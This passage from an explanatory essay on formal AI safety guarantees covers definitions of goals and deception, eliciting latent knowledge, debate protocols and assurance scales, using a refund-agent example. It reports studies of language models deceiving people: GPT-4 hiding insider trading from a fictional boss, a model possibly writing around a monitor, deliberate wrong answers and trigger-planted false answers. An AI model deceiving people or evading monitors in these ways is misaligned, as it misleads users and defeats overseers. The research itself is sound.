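2. If somebody changes the activations so that h returns a different goal, G′, the network chooses the option that is best for G′.

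Once somebody has chosen h, X, the list of possible goals and the way to change the activations, every term is exact. For a small network, a verifier might be able to prove the statement. But whether h identifies the network's goal is still a matter of interpretation. Suppose a probe of the refund agent returns "keep payments low", and changing the activations makes the agent give more generous refunds. The pattern the probe detects might be the agent's goal, but it might also represent the shop's instructions or a strict clerk whom the model is imitating. The formal statement could be true in all three cases.

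The choice between R and −R also arises here. One network might calculate a score for each option and pick the highest, while another calculates the negative of that score and picks the lowest. Anyone who reads the weights can tell the two networks apart, but can't tell from the weights whether the second is minimising a cost or failing at a goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) illustrates what interpretability research can establish. It studies a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. Probes of the model's activations recovered multi-step plans and a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations shifted from encoding the map towards encoding the next move.

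This is good evidence that the model represents where the goal square is, but it doesn't show that the model has the goal of reaching it. A model with the goal of avoiding the square would also need to represent its position. The paper notes that no established method can reliably attribute goals to such systems. Proving that a probe works on every input would be harder still, since Ladner and Althoff's certificates for GPT-2 cover only one layer at a time.

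Researchers also lack reliable examples on which to test a goal detector. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that labelling an example as strategic requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. For current language models, the paper considers such claims difficult at best and possibly underdetermined at worst. In one of its examples, developers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get past a monitor, or it may just have had a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities.

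Smith and colleagues suggest putting a model in closely related scenarios to see whether its behaviour changes as a plan would require. This resembles the experiments with the mouse, so researchers would need behavioural evidence to check their internal evidence. The essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even a well-supported reading of a model's internals won't convince people to take strong action unless it leads to behavioural evidence they can understand.

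### Goals as useful descriptions

There may be no hidden fact about what a network's goal is. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's position as roughly that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only ask how well that description fits its behaviour. On this view, "wants to cheat customers but always fails" is just an unhelpful way to describe an agent that pays its customers.

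This is a reasonable answer to the puzzle about R and −R. It also makes goals easier to formalise, because "has goal G" can then mean a high score on a measure like MacDermott and colleagues'. But it doesn't solve the problem that CoinRun raises. During training, "gets the coin" and "runs to the end of the level" described the agent equally well, but they implied different behaviour if somebody moved the coin, and only one turned out to be right. People mostly ask about an AI system's goals to find out what it will do in untested situations, and two descriptions that fit all the existing evidence can imply different behaviour there.

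Someone who accepts Dennett's view could leave out the word "goal" and state the prediction directly. The shop might require that the agent pay every refund the warehouse has confirmed, even when refusing would save money and nobody would notice. That is a claim about inputs and outputs, but the shop would have to define the situations in which nobody would notice.

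## Claims about honesty and deception

The refund agent's last claim was that it does not intend to deceive customers. Researchers have exact definitions of intention, even if they are hard to apply to a trained network. "Deceive" causes further trouble, partly because people run three ideas together:

- A speaker is *truthful* if what it says is true.
- A speaker is *honest* if it believes what it says.
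- A speaker is *non-deceptive* if it doesn't intentionally cause false beliefs.

Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 14 days to 30 but forgets to update one page of its manual. An agent that relies on the old page and tells a customer on day 20 that she is too late is honest but not truthful. An agent that also believes the old page but says "30 days" to calm an angry customer is dishonest, though what it says happens to be true. An agent that knows the period is 30 days might tell the customer on day 20 that many shops allow only 14, hoping that she will give up. The statement is true and the agent believes it, but the agent is trying to deceive her.

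Truthfulness is the easiest of the three to formalise because it doesn't depend on the agent's state of mind, whereas honesty and non-deception both depend on what the agent believes. Panigrahy and Sharan define safety as never making a false claim, which is a form of truthfulness. The shop could require that every delivery date the agent gives match the date in the shop's records.

### Deception in a causal game

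A causal game is a causal model in which some of the variables are players' decisions. In the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, an agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief, like intention, is defined here by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

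In the war game from the previous section, the army is strong with probability 0.9, and the enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The army does best by always defending, and the enemy does best by attacking only if the army retreats. A weak army therefore gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating.

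A weak army that defends meets all three conditions for φ = "the army is strong". It defends to prevent an attack. The enemy stays away, as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak. The enemy therefore falsely believes that the army is strong. The army would have defended whether it had observed that it was strong or weak, so it does not believe that it is strong.

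That last verdict is right for an odd reason. By the same test, the army doesn't believe that it is weak either, although it has just observed that it is. The army acts the same way whether it is weak or strong, so its behaviour reveals no belief about its strength. The test would also give the same result for a salesman who praises every car, whether he had inspected the cars and was lying or had never looked at them.

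Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into an automatic check and used it during training to replace deceptive policies with one already known to be safe. In two test games, the agent learned the best honest policy. A rival method, which trained the agent as though it couldn't influence the other player, failed in a game where the agent could earn points only by informing the other player. The check assumes that the other player's policy is fixed, and a realistic problem would have too many situations to check.

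### Definitions based on effects and mechanisms

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intention and borrows from biologists' work on animal signals. It counts a signal as deceptive if:

- the receiver's response benefits the sender, or could do so;
- the response is rational, given what the receiver believes;
- the receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

This definition removes one mental term but keeps another, because its last condition refers to what the sender believes. Comparing the receiver's belief with the facts would avoid that, but then any mistake that happened to benefit the sender might count as deception. To separate deception from error, the survey also includes signs of strategy. The signal should become more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, recur in similar situations, and measurably change what the receiver does.

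Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that deceptive-looking output may not come from a deceptive mechanism. He imagines a program that tosses two coins. One decides whether it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program trades and doesn't admit it, but the effect on the user has no influence on whether it conceals the trade. Biased coins could make this result more common without making the program deceitful.

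Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system knows, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. To look for it, he compares the scores a model gives to "admit" and "deny" before it randomly selects its words. If the model favours false denials after trading but not false confessions when it hasn't traded, the benefit of misleading the user is probably affecting its choice. This comparison doesn't establish whether the objective came from the prompt, training or the model itself. In his experiments on two families of open models, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the supposed mechanism. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a deceptive answer.

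The table applies the three definitions to the customer on day 20 and to a customer who asks the agent to play a crooked shopkeeper for fun:

| | Causal game | Survey | Shkolnikov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake about the refund period | Not deception: the agent believes what it says | Not deception: the agent and the customer believe the same thing | Not deceit: the agent misrepresents nothing it knows |
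| Playing a crooked shopkeeper | Not deception: the customer isn't fooled | Not deception: the customer isn't fooled | Not deceit: the agent doesn't intend to mislead her |
| "Many shops allow only 14 days" | Deception, if the agent says it to make her give up | Deception, if her giving up benefits the agent | Unclear: the statement is true |

Under all three definitions, an honest mistake does not count as deception, but only because each definition assumes something about what the agent believes or knows. The causal-game definition handles true but misleading statements well because it concerns what the listener comes to believe, whatever sentence caused the belief. Shkolnikov's comparison sorts answers into true and false, so it would have to be extended to cover a choice between two true sentences.

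In role-play, it can be unclear who the audience is, so someone has to choose the target T before applying the definition of deception. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager, and it traded on an insider tip and hid this from its boss. If T is the boss, the model deceived T. But the boss was fictional, and the researchers who wrote the scenario could read everything.

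### What a network believes

To use any of these definitions, a developer needs to know what the network believes, and there is no agreed definition of belief for a network. Smith and colleagues treat beliefs as Dennett treats goals, so a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict its behaviour. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it wants and what it does. A hungry dog wants food, so its movements show where it thinks the food is. This is harder with a language model because we are unsure of its goals as well as its beliefs.

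It is harder to tell whether a model is lying in conversation, where its only actions are its words. When a man says the ice on a lake is safe, the best evidence that he is lying is his refusal to step on it. A chatbot that only talks provides no comparable evidence. Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may be easier to study because their actions can be compared with their statements.

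They describe three kinds of doubt that make it hard to label examples for testing a deception detector:

- *Reflex or strategy.* An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.
- *Role-play.* One test casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When asked who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
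- *Changed beliefs.* When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it said that it was Qwen and was hard to talk out of it. If the prompt had changed its belief, it was being honest.

In another test, a user asks for a single-letter answer to a biology question and says that a correct answer will help him make a bioweapon. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, gave a wrong answer, but often went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt his plan. The wrong answer looks like a deliberate lie, but a liar would not usually add that explanation.

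Smith and colleagues also consider ways around the problem. Researchers could look for lies instead of deception, but a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so they would still need to identify beliefs. They could train a known belief into a model, but then they would have to check whether the model had acquired it. They could also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2025 this worked for complicated deception, because models struggled to carry it out without writing down a plan, but the paper warns that later models may not need to. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but the paper argues that nobody can currently test whether it does.

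A model's ratings of its own answers can help detect deception, but they are a poor basis for defining it. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. Models often said they could firmly defend a deceptive answer while rating it as unlikely to be true. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, using low truth ratings to identify deceptive answers scored up to 0.99 when a prompt had asked for falsehoods and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. However, some models trained to answer falsely in response to a hidden trigger rated those false answers as likely to be true. Asad and colleagues say that such ratings don't directly establish what a model believes.

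A model may sometimes have no belief against which to check its honesty. In an example from Shkolnikov, a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". If many copies run without randomness up to that point, they are all in the same state. The user then turns randomness on and asks for the number. If one copy answers 7 and another answers 3, neither can have settled on its own number beforehand, so there is no answer to whether the model reported its secret number honestly.

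### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know about the theft and still correctly predict that the footage will look normal. Its developers want a "reporter", a function R that reads the AI's activations and reports whether, as far as the AI knows, the diamond is still there.

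Developers can train the reporter, R, on cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter translates the information encoded in the AI, while another predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two give the same answers whenever that person would be right, so the training data may not distinguish them. They disagree when the person would be wrong, which is when the developers most need help.

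The requirement seems easy to write:

for every x in X, R(x) = K(x)

K(x) is what the AI knows about the diamond in situation x. But nobody has found a definition of K that researchers generally accept, and the obvious candidates fail:

- K(x) could be the truth about the diamond. R would then have to answer correctly even when the AI has no idea.
- K(x) could be whatever a particular probe finds in the activations. But the probe might have found the AI's prediction of what people will conclude.
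- K(x) could be the belief that best explains the AI's behaviour. But if the AI only predicts footage, "it knows where the diamond is" and "it knows which pixels will light up" may explain its predictions equally well.

The AI may not divide the world into objects such as diamonds. In that case, someone has to decide which of its internal patterns count as knowledge about a diamond. Even human beliefs can lack exact content. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat pocket.

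### Debate

Some theorems guarantee that an answer is correct, whatever the system that gave it believes. They build on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version with two AI systems that argue against each other in front of a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

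*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions by a process the theorem doesn't describe. In the main theorem, debater A answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question and debater B disputes that answer.

- **Hypotheses.** A procedure of T steps would usually settle the question if people made every judgement it calls for. Each person's answer to a given question is an independent random draw with a fixed probability of "yes", and both debaters have access to the same oracle. If the probabilities of "yes" all change by at most δ, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The debaters can also question separate copies of each other.
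- **Conclusion.** There are honest strategies for A and B with the following property. If the right answer is "yes", an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, however powerful. If it is "no", an honest B wins with probability at least 3/5. The honest debaters need roughly K²T log T steps, and the number of human answers the judge needs depends on K but not on T.

Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes errors as rare as anyone wants.

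In one of the paper's examples, A reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At each judgement, A states a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that people would find a clear flaw in a study. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither can control it, and use it to choose "flaw" or "no flaw". B can stop the debate at any step and challenge the stated probability. The judge then asks many people that question, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

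The condition on K excludes arguments in which every detail matters. Suppose an audit of 1,000 refunds passes only if people approve all of them. If the chance of approval falls from 1 to 0.999 for each refund, the chance that the audit passes falls from 1 to about 0.37, so K must be above 600. The number of human answers grows with K², so asking people about all 1,000 refunds would take fewer answers. Even when K is 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question with the constants in the paper, though better constants may be possible.

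Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a Lean proof that the debate protocol is correct. The proof counts only oracle queries, not other computing time or memory, and it slightly weakens the condition on K, which makes the theorem a little stronger. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem". The Lean proof is good reason to trust the mathematics, but it doesn't involve a trained network.

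The theorem establishes that honest strategies can win, but not that training will find them. Once the system is in use, the paper proposes trusting A's answer unless B objects, so a B that has not learned to spot A's mistakes would let them through. "Right" means whatever the procedure would conclude from people's judgements, so if everyone who examined the vault were fooled by the picture of the diamond, the theorem's guarantee would apply to the debater who said that the diamond was there.

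### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to identify which, and that may be practically impossible. The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by making A write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge, which can take a huge amount of work.

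*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover scores by picking a subclaim and saying correctly whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1 per cent chance of being false, and the prover has almost nothing to gain.

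The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns an equilibrium in which the prover does nearly as well as possible against an estimator that responds nearly as well as possible. Its two main conditions are that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that if each answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. If each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of all questions, where d is the number of levels of subclaims, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly.

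That allowance shrinks very fast. When two thirds of studies support a drug, the paper gives ρ = 4 for the claim that most do. With ten levels and ε = 0.01, guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy requires each condition to fail on at most about 2 questions in a billion. Both players must also come within about 2 billionths of a point of their best possible scores.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

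Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from the prover's average score whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is good, since a prover could also score well by fooling a weak one. Whether training reaches the right equilibrium is a separate problem. Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) note that existing methods for learning such games can need computation per round that grows with the number of possible moves, and in a debate a move can be any text. They give a more efficient method, but their result is for a particular algorithm with its own assumptions and doesn't automatically apply to how developers train language models. The choice of equilibrium matters too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proves that in a related prover-verifier game, having the prover move first leads to useless solutions.

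### Models that prove their answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that two debaters may not be equally able and may both be untruthful, so they use a single prover instead. An earlier result shows that this is impossible for some procedures that rely on an oracle, because the verifier has to check every answer when every answer matters. The paper's theorems cover procedures whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, and procedures whose oracle has a simple algebraic form.

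Spot checks show why tolerance for error helps. If it takes errors in at least 1 per cent of the answers to change the result, 300 random checks will miss such a set of errors only about 5 per cent of the time. But a legal contract, one of the paper's main examples, can lack this tolerance because a single comma can ruin it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

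*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest guarantee about a trained network. The model answers a question and then, acting as the prover, must convince a verifier, a simple program that people have written and analysed, that the answer is correct. For every question and every possible prover, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most a fixed bound s.

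For example, a model might output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53. A wrong answer can't pass this kind of check, whatever model produced it, so s is 0 here.

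This guarantee doesn't depend on training or on any equilibrium. Training affects only how often the verifier accepts the model's answers. If training fails, the verifier rejects them, which is inconvenient but safe. If the verifier accepts the model's answers with probability β on questions from some distribution, the model is correct with probability at least β − s on that distribution. Developers can estimate β by testing. Amit and colleagues also prove that one of their training methods converges, but only under conditions, such as convexity, that deep networks don't generally meet.

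The guarantee needs an exact definition of a correct answer and a verifier that applies it without error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for verifier errors, which matters if the verifier is a person. For the refund agent, a verifier could confirm that a payment matches an order, or that a quoted refund period matches the current policy. The verifier would accept the statement "many shops allow only 14 days" if it were true, regardless of what the agent intended the customer to conclude.

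## Proposed rankings of safety guarantees

A check that rejects every wrong common divisor is clearly better evidence than a model's rating of its own answers. Most comparisons are less obvious, and several groups have proposed scales to make them easier.

Dalrymple and colleagues separately rank the approaches to each of the three components of guaranteed safe AI. They order the approaches by how much safety each would provide if implemented, regardless of how difficult it would be to implement.

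| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI that generates causal models | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
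| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks recognise some concepts | Fuzzing |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
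| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known amount of coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues put Bengio's method of weighting many theories at level 2 for world models, where developers test only whether the AI gives enough weight to known scientific models. The first big change comes at level 3, where human experts check every assumption. Level 4 replaces their judgement with a proof that the model allows for everything the laws of physics allow. At level 5, the guarantee holds whatever the facts about the world are.

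Specifications become exact at level 3. Level 4 is less exact in one respect, because it uses a neural network to classify whether a word such as "injured" applies. Words have open texture, meaning that their definitions can't settle every unforeseen case, which suggests that nobody could write a level 7 specification in advance.

Verifiers up to level 7 can find failures but can't put an upper limit on how many remain. A search that would eventually cover every input doesn't show how much it has covered at any given time. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Level 8 is the most doubtful of these. A verifier that had covered 99.99 per cent of the 16.8 million sequences in Gross and colleagues' experiment would leave about 1,700 unchecked, and an attacker would need only one that causes a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that level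 10 adds little to a formal proof at level 9, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof.

### The refund agent on the three scales

The four claims about the shop's refund agent could reach roughly these levels:

| Claim | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The program can't write outside its folder | 5 on paper, 3 on a real computer | 3 | 9 |
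| (b) No refund is above 100 dollars | 5 on paper, 3 on a real computer | 3 | 10, if a line of code enforces the cap |
| (c) Customers rarely lose money | 3 at best | 3, for misdirected refunds | 10 |
| (d) The agent doesn't intend to deceive | 0 to 2 | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 to 5 |

The folder claim and the refund cap hold in every possible world if "the program" means a mathematical object. On a real computer, they also depend on models of the processor and the operating system, which experts have audited but nobody has derived from physics.

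The loss claim can't reach level 5 for its world model, because it would have to hold in every possible world, including one where the customer's bank collapses an hour after the refund. Few claims about people could meet that requirement. The loss claim still gets the top verifier level, 10, because its proof only multiplies two error rates and adds up the risk over 1,000 messages. If the agent named a wrong account ten times as often as the shop assumed, the true bound would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, but the verifier would still be at level 10.

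The claim that an AI does not deceive is hard to specify. Human judges could assess it, an AI could apply a written rule, or a logical formula could include a deception detector. Only the formula would give a verifier an exact statement to prove, and the proof would be about the detector's labels rather than deception itself.

### Older scales from engineering

Engineers have ranked safety and security evidence for decades. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which balance assurance against cost and feasibility. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) keeps all seven. Each level adds to the demands of the one below:

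| Level | Main new demand |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against the product's documentation |
| EAL2 | Design information and test results from the developer |
| EAL3 | Wider test coverage and security controls on the development site |
| EAL4 | Source code for the evaluators to inspect |
| EAL5 | A design in a notation with restricted syntax and defined meaning |
| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy |
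| EAL7 | A formal specification and high-level design, with a proof that they match |

Even EAL7 requires no proof about the code itself, so the seL4 proofs go further in that respect. The level also doesn't determine which threats the evaluators consider. In 2002 Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate against requirements that assumed its users weren't hostile.

IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, instead sets limits on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) have one limit for functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or constant use:

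| Level | Failures each time a rarely needed function is called on | Failures per hour of frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can calculate such rates for parts that wear out at random. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes a failure whenever the same conditions arise, so the standard instead lists suitable methods for software at each level. It recommends formal methods from SIL 2 and highly recommends them at SIL 4.

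The aviation standard DO-178C assigns software a level based on the worst result a failure could have. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A (catastrophic), 69 at level B (hazardous), 62 at level C (major), 26 at level D (minor) and none at level E (no effect on safety). DO-333, a supplement on formal methods published in 2011, adds no levels. It lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they justify that the method is sound, state and defend their assumptions, and confirm that the formal requirements match the original ones. The last condition requires faithfulness, which Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale does not include.

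*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies, a scheme that resembles the Common Criteria. At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. A second-level audit takes months and includes staff interviews and internal documents. The third level is continuous oversight over several years with full access, and the fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a company with large resources. In January 2026 the top two levels weren't yet feasible. The levels measure the auditors' confidence in their findings, so an audit could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

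### Specifiable and nonspecifiable safety

All these scales assume that somebody can write down at least some requirements. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a forum post from 2021, considers how far that might be possible for safe AI as a whole:

- *Formally specifiable safety.* Someone will eventually write down what safety means and find a computational version of it.
- *Informally specifiable safety.* Someone will write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but no computational version will be possible.
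- *Nonspecifiable safety.* Nobody will ever write it down.

The post questions the line between the first two, since the difference may be only a matter of tools. It suggests "intractably" formal as a better description of the second, because a job that needs ten times as much engineering is in practice out of reach. That tenfold difference matters less now that AI agents write proofs with millions of lines. In any case, a theorem doesn't need a computable definition, since undecidable properties can have exact formal statements.

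The division is more useful for individual claims than for safety as a whole. The folder claim is formally specifiable. Privacy might have looked nonspecifiable until differential privacy made one part of it exact. Other concepts may remain nonspecifiable even though people apply them easily. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could typically program a method she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

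A specification can be useful even without a proof. In a reply to *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a researcher who works on testing tools points out that once people have written a safety property in code, a computer can search for counterexamples. Writing the property down also helps them work out what they mean.

### When one guarantee is stronger than another

Some guarantees can be put in order without any scale. Suppose one theorem proves conclusion C₁ from assumptions A₁, and another proves C₂ from A₂. The first is at least as strong if

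A₂ implies A₁, and C₁ implies C₂

One guarantee is at least as strong as another if it proves at least as much without assuming more. For example, a no-crash theorem for inputs up to 128 MB is stronger than the same theorem for inputs up to 64 MB. But neither the folder claim nor the refund cap implies the other, so this rule can't rank them.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, reaches a similar view from engineering practice. Tan's framework requires some AI outputs to pass an exact check, others to pass a filter with a measured error rate, and others to get approval from an authorised person. These requirements give different kinds of guarantee, and Tan does not place them on a common scale.

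A sound exact check gives a stronger guarantee than a statistical filter for the same formal requirement, because no output that passes the check violates the requirement. Developers can only estimate the filter's error rate. If they find no errors in 299 accepted outputs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 per cent, and lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 outputs with no errors. The exact check still isn't better in every way, because it might reject nearly everything. Tan adds that the comparison fails when the requirements differ, so an exact check of a narrow requirement isn't stronger than a statistical guarantee of a broad one.

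*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes a single ranking of safety guarantees, based on how many adversarial scenarios each one covers. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs somebody tested, a distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every action the AI could take. Moon and Varshney reach the universal level by treating the AI as a black box that may return any action, and proving that the software around it blocks every action that breaks the policy.

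Moon and Varshney's proof covers PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. It assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, so a bug in the operating system could still let an action bypass that interface. They also exclude truthfulness and non-deception. If the refund agent is allowed to send messages, a false message can be a permitted action. A "universal" guarantee therefore covers every scenario, but only for the properties proved, and it outranks a test only if both concern the same property.

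To compare a narrow proof with weak evidence for a broad claim, the shop would need to know what causes its serious incidents. Suppose stray file writes cause 1 per cent of them and wrongful refusals cause the rest. A proof of the folder claim would prevent that 1 per cent, while a filter that halved wrongful refusals would prevent almost 50 per cent. If an attacker were looking for weaknesses, past incidents would be a poor predictor of future ones, and the folder proof might be far more useful than the filter.

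### Why a higher level can be less safe

The scale ranks methods without regard to the numbers they produce. A verifier that proves a failure probability of at most 0.9 reaches level 9 because its bound is sound. Three thousand random tests without a failure reach only level 3, but if the tests resemble real use, most people would rather rely on them than on that bound.

The other two scales have similar exceptions. For specifications, a rule that refunds may go only to the card used for the purchase is at level 3. A formula that uses a network to label payments "harmful" is at level 4, but an AI searching for profitable actions might find payments that the network mislabels. For world models, the assumption that customers may send any text at any time is more reliable than a detailed model of what they usually send.

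Monitoring a system in use can catch problems that a proof misses, such as worn brakes in a lift. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ranks five methods by rigour, with simulation at the bottom, live monitoring in the middle and theorem proving at the top, but treats its formal techniques as complementary.

High levels can also make people overconfident. Greg Anderson, a researcher quoted in *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, calls this a classic problem in formal verification.

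### Whether the weakest component decides

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks methods for checking a language model's reasoning from L0 to L5, based on who supplies the standard of correctness and what a pass guarantees. At L0, the model declares its own work correct. L1 checks the work against fixed rules taken from the problem, and L2 checks it against independent facts. L2 can confirm an answer but can't show that all the answers have been found. For example, substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 is another. L3 rules out missing answers for one property, and L4 does so for a whole domain. L5 would do so for any property, which is impossible in general.

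Parts of the same method can get very different grades on this scale. Yin considers a system that uses Lean to check each step of a model's reasoning. Lean's kernel gets L4, but a language model writes the statements that Lean checks, and those get L0. A valid proof gives no assurance about a reasoning step if the statement it proves misrepresents that step, so the L0 part determines how much assurance this system gives.

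When the errors are probabilities, they add up. In the earlier calculation for the shop, most of the 10.5 per cent risk came from possible errors in the world model. A perfect verifier would reduce the total only to 9.5 per cent, so the shop would gain more by improving the world model.

The lowest of Dalrymple and colleagues' three numbers doesn't necessarily give the strength of the whole guarantee, because level 3 for a world model isn't comparable to level 3 for a verifier. An error in the specification may not have a probability. If the shop forgets to count late refunds as losses in its specification, the theorem won't cover them, however much the model or the verifier improves.

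*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that guarantees for some modules still reduce how much of a system people have to control actively. With a proof of the folder claim, the shop's staff could spend less time looking for stray files and more time reading the agent's replies to customers.

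## Safety arguments that combine proofs with other evidence

The shop's staff combine two kinds of evidence when they rely on a proof about stray files and on their own reading of the agent's replies. A safety case sets out such reasoning in a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Engineers combine proofs with other evidence because testing alone can take too long to show that a system is safe enough. An airliner's software, for example, should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support that figure. If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 per cent.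 But if proofs and reviews have already made engineers 95 per cent confident that the software has no critical faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 10n hours without failure.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "no customer loses money through the refund agent". An argument breaks it into smaller claims and explains why they are enough to establish it. The author either supports each of the smallest claims with evidence, such as test results, an audit or a proof, or lists it as an assumption.

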